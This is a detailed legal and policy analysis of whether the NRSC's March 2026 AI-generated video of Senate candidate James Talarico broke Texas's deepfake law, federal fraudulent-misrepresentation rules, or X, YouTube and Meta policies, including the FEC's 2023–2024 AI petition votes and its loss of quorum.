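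Section 251.005 of Title 15 generally exempts out-of-state political committees from chapters 252 and 254, which cover campaign treasurers and financial reports, but not from chapter 255, which contains the deepfake crime. The NRSC, which spends on Senate races across the country, may well qualify as an out-of-state committee, but on the narrow reading that status would not protect it.

Federal law restricts impersonation by candidates and their agents but not by independent groups. Under the narrow reading, the Texas crime would do the opposite, restricting independent groups but not federal candidates. Publishing a deepfake of Talarico on 2 November would have been a Texas offense for the NRSC but not for the campaign of Ken Paxton, who won the Republican runoff. It is hard to see why the legislature would want that result, and the mismatch may be accidental, since the exclusion is decades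 older than the deepfake crime.

In the primary, Paxton's campaign ran an ad with a fake Cornyn dancing with Representative Jasmine Crockett, and Cornyn's campaign used fake scenes of Wesley Hunt. The 30-day window for the primary opened on 1 February, so some showings of those ads may have fallen inside it. But Paxton, Cornyn and Hunt were all running for the Senate, and on either reading section 251.006 would have protected the two candidates who made the ads.

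On a broad reading, section 251.006 excludes federal races from title 15 for everybody. One argument for this reading is that the title does not "apply to" Talarico as either a victim or a defendant, so "injure a candidate" cannot mean injuring him. A prosecutor could answer that the crime also covers intent to "influence the result of an election," which does not depend on who counts as a candidate. The broad reading therefore depends on the premise that title 15 as a whole is about state and local elections.

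The Texas Ethics Commission has repeatedly described title 15 this way. In *Ethics Advisory Opinion No. 445* (2002), it decided that the title did not prevent a former state judge who had moved to the federal bench from spending leftover campaign money. The commission wrote in its notes that the title regulates state and local offices in Texas and does not restrict spending on federal elections. However, it gave "public office" a wider meaning in the rule against personal use of campaign money.

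*Ethics Advisory Opinion No. 513* (2013) exempted a congressional candidate's official campaign committee from title 15's registration and reporting rules. Federal candidates have to raise and spend money through such a committee, so the commission treated it "as if it were the candidate". That reasoning does not extend easily to the NRSC, which is legally distinct from the candidates it helps. The commission would not have needed the comparison if every committee involved in a federal race had already been exempt. The opinion carries a notice that it has since been overruled, modified, clarified or superseded, so its authority is uncertain.

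The commission's regulation follows the statute more closely. According to the Texas Administrative Code's *Federal Candidates and Officeholders*, the laws the commission enforces do not apply to a federal candidate or officeholder, but the regulation does not mention party committees. The deepfake page of *Political Advertising Basics*, the commission's training slides, does not include the federal exclusion, although a short training page is weak evidence about a question it does not discuss.

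The text of section 251.006 favors the narrow reading, although the commission's general statements favor the broad one. Those statements come from disputes about money and reporting, and a criminal court would not have to follow them. They would still help the NRSC, because the commission's longstanding view is good evidence that the title is at least ambiguous, and a judge would have to read an ambiguous title in favor of the accused. The NRSC would probably win on this point, but less certainly than on the date.

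### Federal preemption

Federal law may preempt the Texas deepfake crime in Senate races, even if the Texas legislature meant it to apply to them. Under 52 U.S.C. 30143, the Federal Election Campaign Act and the FEC's rules preempt "any provision of State law with respect to election to Federal office." Read literally, this would preempt even state laws against stealing ballots in a Senate election, which nobody thinks Congress intended.

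The FEC's regulation, 11 CFR 108.7, narrows the clause. Federal law replaces state law on the organization of committees supporting federal candidates, reports of their money, and limits on their contributions and spending. States can still regulate matters such as voter registration, the dates and places of elections, and "voting fraud, theft of ballots, and similar offenses." Deepfakes are on neither list. Texas could argue that its crime is one of the "similar offenses" because it aims to protect voters from fraud, but the named offenses involve registration and voting rather than campaign messages.

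The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, has read the preemption clause narrowly. In *Karl Rove & Co. v. Thornburgh* (1994), a direct-mail firm sued Richard Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, over unpaid bills from his losing Senate campaign. The court held that the federal act did not displace state law on whether Thornburgh was personally liable for the debt. In *Janvey v. Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee* (2013), a court-appointed receiver recovering money for victims of the financier Allen Stanford's fraud used Texas law to reclaim Stanford's donations from national party committees, including the NRSC. The court rejected the committees' argument that federal law preempted the receiver's claims.

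Those decisions show that the NRSC would not be exempt from a Texas law simply because its work concerns federal elections. But they involved debts and fraudulent transfers, which state law regulates for everyone. The deepfake crime comes much closer to the wording of the federal clause, because it applies only to videos connected with elections and prosecuting the NRSC would punish a campaign message in a Senate race.

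Courts elsewhere have found preemption when a state regulated federal campaigns directly. The Eighth Circuit rejected Minnesota's spending limits for congressional candidates in *Weber v. Heaney* (1993), and the Eleventh Circuit rejected a Georgia restriction on fundraising by a state legislator running for Congress in *Teper v. Miller* (1996). Both laws dealt with campaign money, which Congress regulates in detail.

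A New Hampshire dispute is a closer comparison because it concerned messages to voters. The state required anyone conducting a "push poll," a call that spreads negative information under the guise of a survey, to say who was behind it. In *Attorney General v. Bass Victory Committee* (2014), the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that federal law preempted this requirement for a congressional candidate's committee. The FEC had reached a similar conclusion in a 2012 advisory opinion. However, the state requirement overlapped with the federal act's own rules on sponsor disclaimers. Those rules do not cover whether a recorded event really happened, which is what Texas's deepfake crime deals with.

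Texas could say that this leaves room for state law. The NRSC could reply that Congress legislated on campaign impersonation and chose to restrict candidates and their agents more heavily than party committees, so a state should not use criminal law to fill the gap. The Ethics Commission's opinions come close to the NRSC's position. Opinion 445 states without qualification that federal law preempts state regulation of federal elections, which goes further than the Fifth Circuit has gone. The Fifth Circuit's decisions give Texas a reasonable argument but no precedent for punishing the content of an ad in a federal race.

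A judge might never reach the issue, since the window and section 251.006 could resolve the case under state law. A free-speech challenge would be another obstacle, because the Court of Criminal Appeals struck down a neighboring part of section 255.004 in *Ex parte Stafford* in 2024.

### Who could bring a case

The NRSC has its headquarters in Washington, D.C., and under section 251.004, defendants who live outside Texas are tried in Travis County, which includes Austin. The county attorney there prosecutes misdemeanors and could have brought the charge. An individual defendant who lived in Texas would be tried in their home county.

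The state attorney general's power is less certain. In *State v. Stephens* (2021), the Court of Criminal Appeals held that the attorney general could not prosecute election crimes on his own initiative. The court reaffirmed the decision after Republican leaders pressed it to reconsider. As The Texas Tribune reported in *Bill giving attorney general authority to prosecute election crimes* (2025), the court relied on the separation of powers in the state constitution, under which the attorney general can join a criminal case only when a local prosecutor invites him.

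Hughes, who had written the deepfake law, also wrote the legislature's response. His Senate Bill 12 became law on 19 September 2025, according to Plural Policy's *SB 12* (2025). The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) explains that the attorney general now has jurisdiction over crimes in the Election Code and must represent the state in prosecuting them. Police agencies must send him any report that finds probable cause against an identified person, and local prosecutors must, if he asks, give him information about their investigations. The act took effect in early December 2025 and applies only to later events, which would include the March 2026 video.

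Supporters of the act rely on a clause in the state constitution that allows the attorney general to perform other duties "required by law." The old Election Code provided only that he "may" prosecute, so they made prosecution a requirement. But *Stephens*, as the Tribune describes it, rested on the constitution, which an ordinary statute cannot amend. Lawmakers had also considered a constitutional amendment, but it fell 16 votes short in the House. A defendant charged by the attorney general without local consent would have had a serious objection, regardless of the evidence about the video.

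Ken Paxton, the attorney general in March 2026, had an obvious personal interest in whether the NRSC was charged. He was then running against Cornyn, whom the NRSC backed, and he became Talarico's opponent after winning the runoff, as Serrano reported in *Talarico hopes to turn Ken Paxton's scandals into victory* (2026). A charge in March would have targeted a committee that wanted Paxton to lose, while a charge after May would have helped the Democrat he was trying to beat. The state did continue to pursue other election crimes. Contreras reported in *Texas announces noncitizen voting charges, investigations* (2026) that Texas and federal officials had announced charges in September against seven people over voting by noncitizens.

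Texas normally allows two years to bring a Class A misdemeanor charge, so the deadline for the original post would be March 2028. By then Paxton will have left office. Voters elected Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, to succeed him (Klibanoff, *Democrat Nathan Johnson inherits GOP legal machine as Texas AG*, 2026). Johnson plans to review cases he considers politicized, so he is unlikely to bring a weak case against the Republican Party's Senate committee.

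Talarico could also have gone to court without a prosecutor. Section 273.081 of the Election Code lets anyone harmed or threatened with harm by a violation ask for an injunction. But he would have had to show an actual or threatened violation, and he would have faced the same problems as a prosecutor with the March date and the federal-office exclusion.

Matthew Ferraro, a WilmerHale lawyer who specialized in deepfakes, doubted in 2019 that the law would lead to many cases. He told Route Fifty that legislators were probably "trying to make a statement that the behavior is wrong." Route Fifty added that investigators might struggle to trace a viral video to its maker. Investigators would not have had that problem with the Talarico video, since the NRSC had put its name on it.

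## The Federal Election Commission and AI ads, 2023 to 2026

Almost three years before the NRSC posted its video of Talarico, Public Citizen asked the FEC to declare that the federal impersonation ban covers deepfakes. The commissioners argued about the request for sixteen months and then declined to answer it directly, which left candidates and party committees without a clear answer before the 2026 campaign. Seven months later, the commission lost the quorum it needed to rule on any case.

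### Two petitions in 2023

Public Citizen made its first request, the *Petition for Rulemaking to Clarify that the Law Against "Fraudulent Misrepresentation"* (2023), on 16 May 2023. The group asked the FEC to specify, in a regulation or guidance, that the ban applies when candidates or their agents use deliberately false AI content in campaign ads to misrepresent opponents. It proposed no exception for labeled content.

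Agencies normally publish a rulemaking petition for comment before deciding whether to write a rule, and at the FEC even that step requires four of six votes. On 22 June 2023, the FEC (2023) announced, the notice on Public Citizen's petition fell short. The commissioners split 3–3 along party lines, Gersony (2023) reported for ABC News in *FEC says it doesn't have authority to regulate AI content*. Allen Dickerson, a Republican, told the meeting that the agency had jurisdiction only when a campaign misrepresents itself as acting for another candidate or party. He thought Public Citizen should "take this up with Congress," according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Deepfake Campaign Ads Escape Regulators' Scrutiny*. The Republicans also objected, on technical grounds, that the petition did not name the regulation it sought to change.

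Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, took no position on jurisdiction but voted to publish the petition because public comments often help the commission decide that question. Inside Political Law's *FEC Seeks Comment on AI Petition After Earlier Deadlock* (2023) reports that Dara Lindenbaum, the Democratic chair, voted the same way but said she was "skeptical" that the agency could regulate AI under existing law. The 3–3 vote made the commission look more evenly divided about its powers than it was, since at least four of the six commissioners had doubts or objections.

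Public Citizen submitted a second petition on 13 July. Roll Call's *Group pushing FEC on deepfake ads submitting new petition* (2023) reports that the group believed the new version met both Republican objections. Public Citizen's second petition (2023) identifies 11 CFR 110.16(a) as the regulation to amend. To show that the FEC already had authority over fraudulent misrepresentation, the group attached Lee Goodman's 2018 policy statement and a 2021 statement that Dickerson himself had signed. Those documents were weaker support than they looked, because both came from cases about fraudulent fundraising, which falls under the other half of the statute.

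The group's second petition expanded the request from "campaign ads" to "campaign ads or other communications," which would include unpaid posts. The new text also exempted any communication with a "clear and conspicuous disclosure" that the content was AI-generated and did not represent real events.

On 10 August the commissioners voted unanimously to seek comments. Dickerson joined them but repeated that the issue was one for Congress. The Congressional Research Service noted that the commission had received more than 2,000 comments by the time it decided the matter, including a joint one from 52 members of Congress who supported a rule. The Republican National Committee, a separate body from the NRSC, opposed one. It argued that the ban covers impersonation and not deception in general, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024). It gave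 the example of AI images, posted by Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign, that showed Donald Trump hugging the infectious-disease official Anthony Fauci. In the committee's view, DeSantis's campaign had not broken the law, even though the images were fake, because it had not claimed to act for Trump.

### The votes of 19 September 2024

In August 2024 the three Republican commissioners, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor (2024), used *REG 2023-02 (Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads)* to propose a notice rejecting the petition. Two of the three Democrats, Lindenbaum and Shana Broussard, then worked with Dickerson and Trainor on a compromise, which paired a notice refusing to open a rulemaking with an interpretive rule, an agency's statement of how it reads existing law. The commissioners took up both on 19 September.

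*FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* (Torchinsky and Roberts, 2024) reports that the commission refused a rulemaking by 3–1, with two abstentions, and then approved the two compromise documents by 5–1. Three votes cannot carry a measure at the FEC, so the 3–1 vote was probably on the Republicans' own draft, and the 5–1 vote disposed of the petition. Weintraub cast the only vote against the interpretive rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024).

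The FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024) briefly explains why the commission refused Public Citizen's request for an interpretation specific to AI. The commission reasoned that the statute is "technology neutral" and already applies to every means of committing the fraud it describes, so it would apply the statute to particular technologies "on a case-by-case basis."

"Technology neutral" means that the same legal test applies whether a candidate forges an opponent's signature or clones the opponent's voice. The ban can apply to deepfakes even though Congress wrote it before they existed, but proving that an ad was made with AI is not enough to show a violation. The commissioners did not settle the question Public Citizen most wanted answered, whether someone who makes a synthetic opponent talk is speaking "for" that opponent. In Public Citizen's *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise'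 Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, Robert Weissman complained that the commission had resolved a question that was "never in doubt."

The interpretive rule's wording slightly favors the narrower reading. The commissioners said the legal question is whether a person fraudulently presents himself or herself as acting for another candidate or party. That is hard to show here, because the NRSC put its own logo on the video and posted it from its own account. But the commissioners also listed "physically altered documents or media" and false statements among the ways to commit the fraud, and Public Citizen could argue that a deepfake is altered media. Weissman accepted that the compromise "at least leaves the question open."

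"Case by case" means that the commission would interpret the ban when someone complained about a particular ad or asked for an advisory opinion, a formal answer about whether a planned activity is legal. This approach is defensible because whether a deepfake deceives people depends on details such as the size of a label, and the commission may write a better rule after reviewing real ads. But until it decides some cases, campaigns have little guidance. Sean Cooksey, then the Republican chairman, wrote in 2024 that the commission had never considered an enforcement case or an advisory opinion involving AI.

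The interpretive rule took effect on 26 September 2024. It expressly does not bind the commission or the public, and it creates no duties, so the NRSC could not have violated it. The rule clarified only that using AI would not excuse the committee if the video otherwise broke the existing statute.

### The dispute over the agency's power

Cooksey made the fullest case against a rule in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*. He argued that Congress lets the FEC write only the rules necessary to carry out the campaign act, which has no general ban on deceiving voters. In his reading of past cases, even attributing an invented statement to an opponent is generally lawful if a proper disclaimer identifies the real source. He cited the LaRocco postcards and a later complaint against Doug LaMalfa's campaign over a website that attacked another candidate, Aanestad. The FEC's analysis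 in that case was that the site would have been unlawful only if it had passed itself off as Aanestad's own, and nothing on it suggested that.

The few court decisions on the ban also support Cooksey's position. In *United States v. Prall* (2019), a federal court in Texas held that the statute covers misrepresentation of "campaign authority", not fraudulent misrepresentation in general. That case was about fundraising, and other courts would not have to follow it, but the NRSC would have quoted it.

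These precedents support the NRSC's position more than they support Cooksey's claim that the commission could not write a rule. The agency already had a regulation on fraudulent misrepresentation and could have explained how it applied to deepfakes without expanding its own jurisdiction. It could have adopted a rule that an openly sponsored deepfake does not violate the ban. Cooksey also cited several bills in Congress as evidence that the FEC lacked the power Public Citizen wanted it to use. But two of those bills, as he described them, would have prohibited "any person" from distributing certain deceptive fakes. Their sponsors could have wanted that even if they believed existing law already covered candidates.

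Cooksey doubted that the agency knew enough about AI to regulate it. He wrote that campaigns had made little use of the technology and that doctored images were an old problem. He cited a composite photograph that Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff circulated in 1950, which showed Senator Millard Tydings with Earl Browder, a former leader of the American Communist Party. People quickly recognized the picture as a fake, but Tydings still lost his seat. The example supports Cooksey's point that such tricks are not new, but it gives little reason to rely on voters to see through them. The NRSC has since run a series of AI ads, so his point about limited use is out of date.

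His last objection was that a rule against deceptive AI ads would be unconstitutional because it would restrict political speech based on its content. He expected a court to reject such a rule because the government had milder options, such as requiring disclosure. But Public Citizen's proposal would have let a candidate publish any deepfake with an adequate label. The group also argued that the First Amendment does not protect fraud.

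In its comment *REG 2023-02* (2024), the Institute for Free Speech doubted that the label exception would solve much. It predicted that many speakers would leave the label off because it would weaken their message. The FEC would then have to judge whether each unlabeled fake was "damaging" to a candidate and whether it was a parody. Its example was the January 2024 robocalls that used a synthetic voice of President Biden to tell New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Biden was not on that ballot, had not campaigned there, and belonged to a party whose national committee did not recognize the contest. The institute asked how the commission could decide whether the calls had damaged him.

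That is a fair difficulty for the Biden calls but not for the Talarico video, which a Republican committee released to make a Democratic nominee look extreme. The FEC has defined "damaging" communications as those intended to suppress votes for the person misrepresented. Parody is a harder problem. The institute recalled a complaint about the musician Kid Rock, who promoted a Senate campaign in 2017 and later said it was a joke to sell concert tickets. Three commissioners voted to dismiss the case, while a fourth and the agency's lawyers treated the campaign as real. Commissioners could easily have disagreed in the same way about whether the Talarico video was parody, since it was a "dramatic reading" with a whispering echo and a meme scream.

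Lindenbaum and Broussard, both Democrats, held the deciding votes. With Weintraub and one Republican, they could have opened a rulemaking, and without a Republican they could have forced another deadlock. Instead they "helped craft" the interpretive rule, according to Common Dreams' *'Spineless': Democracy Watchdog Condemns FEC Refusal to Act on Election Deepfakes*. In their 2024 *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*, they called the rule a bipartisan step that gave campaigns clarity before the 2024 election, but only a "small piece of the puzzle." They hoped that Congress would pass broader laws and wrote that the states were leading the way.

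The first state law the commissioners cited was Texas's criminal ban on deepfakes, which they accurately described as applying within 30 days of an election. They did not mention that the Texas code excludes candidates for federal office from the title that contains the ban. The FEC regulates only federal races, so a state law that may not apply to those races does little to fill the gap they left. Their observation that a candidate's campaign is more likely than a "rogue actor" to obey a disclaimer requirement was a reason to think a rule for candidates would work.

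Weintraub accepted that the statute limited the commission but thought it could still have done something useful. According to The Regulatory Review, she wrote that the commission could have finished a rule before the November 2024 election if it had moved faster. She wanted the rule to explain how to identify fraudulent misrepresentation, what effect a disclaimer has, and whether a deepfake must be "deliberately deceptive" to break the law. A complaint about the Talarico video would have raised all three questions. Her position avoids the weakest parts of the other two because she did not need to show, as Public Citizen did, that the ban covers every deceptive deepfake, and she did not treat doubts about the ban's reach as a reason to say nothing about it.

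### Would the requested rule have covered the video?

If the commission had adopted Public Citizen's text word for word in 2024, the rule would have covered an unpaid post on X, because the text applied to communications other than ads. The NRSC also deliberately made AI-generated content that was false in at least one respect, since Talarico never gave the performance. Although the committee would have said that the tweets were real, the video also contained thirty added words that were not.

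The AI label would probably not have qualified for the exception, which required a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure. The FEC already uses that phrase in its rules on sponsor disclaimers, where a notice fails if it is difficult to read or easy to overlook. Small, faint type that a forensics expert missed would have trouble meeting that standard. The notice also had to state that the content "does not represent real events." The words "AI GENERATED" don't state that, and a viewer could take them to mean that the NRSC had used AI to clean up the sound or design the background. The fuller disclosure in the press release would not have counted, because the notice had to be in the communication itself.

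A bad label alone would not have proved a violation. The statute applied only to people who "fraudulently misrepresent" others, and Public Citizen agreed that a parody is not a fraud if its purpose and effect are not to deceive voters. In a fundraising case under the same statute, one federal court asked whether a misrepresentation was "reasonably calculated to deceive persons of ordinary prudence and comprehension." The NRSC could have pointed to the narrator and the comic sound effects, but Public Citizen would have had the stronger argument because those do not reveal that the video's Talarico is synthetic.

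The rule Public Citizen requested would not have covered the NRSC's video, because it applied to "candidates or their agents" and the NRSC is a party committee with no known instructions from a candidate. Public Citizen could not have asked the FEC for a broader rule, because a regulation cannot cover people whom the statute leaves out. Public Citizen (2023) conceded this limit but defended the rule as a "very important first step" because candidates and their agents were already behind many of the deepfakes in the 2024 campaign. That was a reasonable judgment in 2023, but the most elaborate deepfake of a Senate candidate in March 2026 came from a party committee.

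If evidence showed that Cornyn's campaign had asked for the video or helped write it, the requested rule would have applied to the NRSC as the campaign's agent, and the faint label would have been a poor defense. Without such evidence, the rule's clearest targets in the Texas race would have been the candidates. Cornyn's campaign put no AI label on its fake scenes of Wesley Hunt, and under Public Citizen's reading, showing an opponent doing something he never did is enough for a violation.

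A rule that restricted candidates but not party committees might also have led the committees to make deepfakes that campaigns would otherwise have made themselves. A campaign that wanted a fake of its opponent could have hoped that the party would make one independently. The NRSC might still have used a larger label to avoid an argument over whether it was someone's agent, but nothing would have required it to.

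The rule might not have survived until 2026. In June 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide what a statute means without deferring to an agency's reading of ambiguous wording. A candidate accused under the new rule would have argued that making an opponent appear to speak is not speaking "for" him, and the court would have given the FEC's opinion on that limited weight.

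### How the commission lost its quorum

All six commissioners who decided the petition in September 2024 were still at the agency at the end of that year. By the following spring, Cooksey and Dickerson had resigned and President Trump had fired Weintraub, leaving three commissioners, one short of a quorum. Trainor left about five months later to run for Congress in Texas and lost (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections).

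When the NRSC posted the Talarico video, the commission had only two members, Lindenbaum and Broussard. Both had helped write the rule that the agency would judge AI ads case by case, but they could not apply it. Federal law requires four commissioners to open an investigation, impose a penalty or issue an advisory opinion. With fewer than four, the commission also could not hold meetings. The agency's staff kept publishing campaign finance reports and flagging problems such as excessive contributions.

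From the spring of 2025, the FEC lacked the quorum it needed to issue advisory opinions. Normally, a committee could have described a planned deepfake to the FEC and asked whether it was legal, and a candidate could have asked whether a given label was enough. The answers would have been public, and other campaigns could have relied on them for similar ads. The interpretive rule depended on a series of such decisions, but before the quorum lapsed the commission had issued no AI opinion that would have helped the NRSC or Talarico.

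By December 2026 more than 300 enforcement matters were waiting, and the gap had lasted longer than any before it. Roughly a third of those matters were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. That limit normally runs from the violation, not the complaint, so it keeps running while a commission cannot meet. The agency was also losing the people needed to work through the backlog. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that the agency, in its financial report for 2026, estimated it had lost about 229 years of institutional knowledge through departures that year.

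### What would have happened to a complaint

Anyone may file a sworn complaint with the FEC. The agency's staff send a copy to the accused, who has 15 days to explain why the commission should take no action. The general counsel then recommends what to do. Four commissioners must vote that there is "reason to believe" a violation occurred before an investigation can begin, and four must later find "probable cause." The commission then tries to negotiate a settlement, usually with a civil penalty. If the talks fail, it needs four votes to sue.

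A complaint about the Talarico video on 11 March 2026 would have stopped before the first of those votes. The NRSC could have received and answered it, and the lawyers could have drafted a recommendation, but two commissioners could not have acted on that recommendation.

The law gives complainants a slow way around an inactive commission. If the FEC has not acted on a complaint within 120 days, the complainant can ask a federal court in Washington to declare the delay contrary to law. A judge who agrees can give the agency 30 days to comply. If the agency still does nothing, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly.

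Senate Majority PAC, which spends money to elect Democrats to the Senate, had already filed an FEC complaint against the NRSC on 13 August 2025. It alleged that the NRSC had spent at least $4.8 million on television ads from accounts that the law reserves for headquarters and legal costs. The FEC took no known action, and after 176 days the group sued the agency, filing its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). These are one side's allegations and don't involve AI, but the case shows how slow this process can be. After almost six months, the group had only begun its suit against the FEC and had not yet taken the NRSC to court.

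On the same timetable, someone who complained about the Talarico video on the day it appeared could have sued the FEC from 9 July. To sue the NRSC before the general election on 3 November, they would have needed a court ruling against the agency by about 4 October. A judge might have hesitated to call the FEC's delay unlawful when the commission had no power to act. In the lawsuit against the NRSC, the court would still have had to decide whether the committee was a candidate's agent. The process might have produced a judgment about the video, but almost certainly not in time for voters to hear of it.

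The Justice Department can prosecute knowing and willful violations without waiting for the FEC. It would also have had to prove both agency and a criminal state of mind to a jury that could see the logo and the label.

No complaint about the video is publicly known. Federal law keeps pending complaints confidential, so one could exist, but political groups that file them usually announce it. Public Citizen mentioned none in its statement on the day the video appeared. In 2024 it had promised to bring "appropriate examples" to the FEC and ask it to find them illegal. The NRSC's video was a poor example because Public Citizen had conceded that the ban does not cover outside groups. This may be as good an explanation for the absence of a complaint as the FEC's lack of a quorum.

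Although the FEC lacked a quorum, the NRSC filed a complaint with it about the Senate race in Alaska a few months after the Talarico video. The complaint accused Dan Sullivan, a candidate who shares his name with the state's Republican senator, and the Democratic strategist Amber Lee of deceiving voters to help Mary Peltola, the leading Democrat. It relied on the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation, according to a news story reposted in Presumptuous Politics' *NRSC Seeks FEC Probe Into Alaska Senate Scheme* (2026). Sullivan was a candidate, so the NRSC did not face the agency problem that a complaint about the Talarico video would have faced. But the commission could not investigate the Alaska complaint either. The NRSC could still use it to attack Peltola in a press release, and Talarico could have used a complaint in much the same way.

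### The nominations of Stow and Woodson

Trump nominated two Republican lawyers, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026, ten months after the quorum lapsed and a month before the NRSC posted the video. The Senate did not act on the nominations until November, when the Rules Committee held a hearing. In *Senate Panel Holds Long-Awaited Hearing for Trump's FEC Picks*, Greenwood (2026) called the hearing a crucial step toward restoring the quorum. The committee approved both nominees on party lines on 1 December.

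The midterm results had made confirming Trump's nominees to the commission urgent for Republicans, who were about to lose their Senate majority. Former Republican commissioners warned the majority leader, John Thune, in a letter that Democrats could block the nominees "indefinitely" (Greenwood, 2026, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*).

The Senate planned to vote on the two nominees on the evening of Monday 7 December, in a single package with more than 100 others. Greenwood wrote that morning that confirmation looked likely. The result remains unconfirmed. *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, a press release from the political reform group Issue One, refers to the Senate's confirmation of the two nominees as if it had happened, but Issue One released it before the vote.

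Confirmation would give the commission four members, two from each party, and every enforcement step would still need four votes. The five-year limit on penalties for the Talarico video would not expire until March 2031, so there would be time to file a complaint. But the complaint would join a backlog of more than 300 matters, many much closer to expiring. To open an investigation, both Democrats would have to accept a reading of the ban that they declined to adopt in 2024, and both Republicans would have to vote to investigate their own party's Senate committee.

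## What online platforms required, 2023 to 2026

On 11 March 2026 the FEC had too few members to act against the NRSC's video, and a Texas prosecutor would have had trouble bringing a case because of both the date and the federal office at stake. X, by contrast, could have taken the post down the same day, and its rules apply all year to anyone with an account, including a party committee. But platforms write and interpret their own rules and can choose not to enforce them. The rules in force that March also differed considerably between companies.

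### X's rule on deceptive media

The NRSC posted the video on X, so X's terms certainly applied. The main rule is in X's policy page *Authenticity* (April 2025). It covers unpaid posts and prohibits certain kinds of deception, but it does not require users to disclose that they used AI.

A fabricated video breaks X's rule only if the user shares it "as authentic" and the fabrication is significant and deceptive and fundamentally changes the meaning. The video must also be capable of causing "widespread confusion on public issues," affecting public safety or causing serious harm. X's examples include AI simulations of real people, but X allows users to share manipulated media "in non-deceptive ways."

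The video plainly simulates a real person, but it is harder to decide whether the NRSC shared it as authentic. The committee put "AI GENERATED" on the screen, and X's policy sets no minimum size for a label. But the label was small and mostly faint, and a viewer who missed it would have had little reason to doubt that Talarico himself was performing.

The NRSC could also argue that the video kept the meaning of tweets Talarico really wrote. This argument is stronger under X's rule, which depends on whether the meaning changed, than under the Texas crime, which depends on whether an action occurred. The thirty added words and the cuts to his thread about mass shootings weaken it. X would still have had to find that the video could cause widespread confusion about a public issue, and it could reasonably have decided either way.

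If X had found a violation, it could have limited the post's spread, required the NRSC to delete it or temporarily locked the account. X permanently suspends accounts at first detection only in severe cases. It says it may take no action when it cannot reliably tell whether media is misleading. It is unknown whether X reviewed the Talarico video.

Before Twitter became X, its *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) also required both deception and likely confusion or harm. Under that policy, Twitter could label misleading posts. X later merged the policy with its rules on spam, impersonation and scams. X told the state in its *California Terms of Service Report* that the merger had not removed or changed any policy language. But the penalties listed on the 2025 page do not include a warning label on a misleading post, which would have been the mildest response to the NRSC's video.

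### Optional and automatic labels on X

X had a "Made with AI" label available by 3 March, eight days before the NRSC posted its video, according to Roboin's *X adds AI labels and paid partnership labels to enhance content transparency* (2026), an article on a technology blog. Users could add the label to new or existing posts. The article describes it as optional, so the NRSC apparently had no duty to use it. It is unclear whether the committee did, or whether X added a label of its own.

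Later that month, X was adding the label to some posts even though the users had not chosen it. Roboin's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (2026) attributes this to a system that checks attached images for signs of AI generation or editing. The article appeared on 24 March and was about images, so it is weak evidence that X could have recognized an AI video on 11 March.

Elon Musk, X's owner, had also promoted an "edited visuals warning" in January. An anonymous account that often announces X features described it as a clear warning on posts that use fake visuals "to trick people." But the company gave few details, according to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026). Campaigns could not have told from the announcement which posts would get the warning.

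After American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, X announced that it would temporarily stop sharing revenue with accounts that posted AI-generated war footage without a label, 404 Media reported. It did not extend this penalty to election videos. Even if it had, the penalty would have had little effect on the NRSC, which relies on donations rather than payments from X.

### If the NRSC had paid X to promote the video

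The Washington Times (2023) reported that X announced the return of political ads in August 2023, after they had been mostly absent from the platform since 2019. The NRSC would have needed X to certify it as a political advertiser before promoting the Talarico video as a campaign ad.

X's policy for political ads, *Political content*, does not require advertisers to disclose AI. It bars them from promoting "false or misleading content." That wording seems broad enough to cover an invented performance, though the policy's examples all concern elections themselves, such as false instructions on how to vote and claims meant to undermine confidence in the result. Advertisers are responsible for finding out which disclaimers the law requires and including them. If an advertiser breaks the policy, X's *Political Ad Advertising Terms and Conditions* allow the company to stop the ad, revoke the advertiser's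 certification or suspend the account.

Paying to promote the video on X would therefore have required the NRSC to complete more paperwork and, under the FEC's rules, include a sponsor disclaimer, but not to tell viewers that the video used AI.

### What YouTube, Google and Meta required

Other large platforms did require sponsors to declare AI content. Google, which owns YouTube, has separate rules for ordinary uploads and for the ads it sells there and elsewhere. For uploads, YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* requires a declaration when realistic content makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't. Almost the same test applies to election ads under Google's *Political content* and to political ads on Facebook and Instagram under Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*. Meta's *Misinformation* has a broader rule for unpaid posts,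 which covers any digitally created or altered photorealistic video.

The details in March 2026 were as follows.

| Content | How the sponsor declares AI | Main exemptions | If the sponsor does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube uploads | Selects "Yes" under "Altered Content" when uploading; YouTube adds a label | Unrealistic scenes and minor edits | YouTube may add a label that the uploader cannot remove; consistent failure can lead to removal of content or loss of ad revenue |
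| Google election ads | Ticks a box in the campaign settings; Google labels some formats and the advertiser labels the rest | Edits that are inconsequential to the ad's claims | Google may suspend the account after at least seven days' warning |
| Unpaid Facebook and Instagram posts | Uses Meta's disclosure tool; Meta adds an "AI info" label | Still images and cartoon-like video | Meta "may apply penalties" |
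| Facebook and Instagram political ads | Declares the AI to Meta, which adds a notice to the ad and its public archive | Edits that are immaterial to the ad's claims | Meta rejects the ad; repeated failure may bring further penalties |

The Talarico video would have required a declaration in all four cases. The NRSC's "real words" defense does not help much, because the tests concern what a person appears to say or do.

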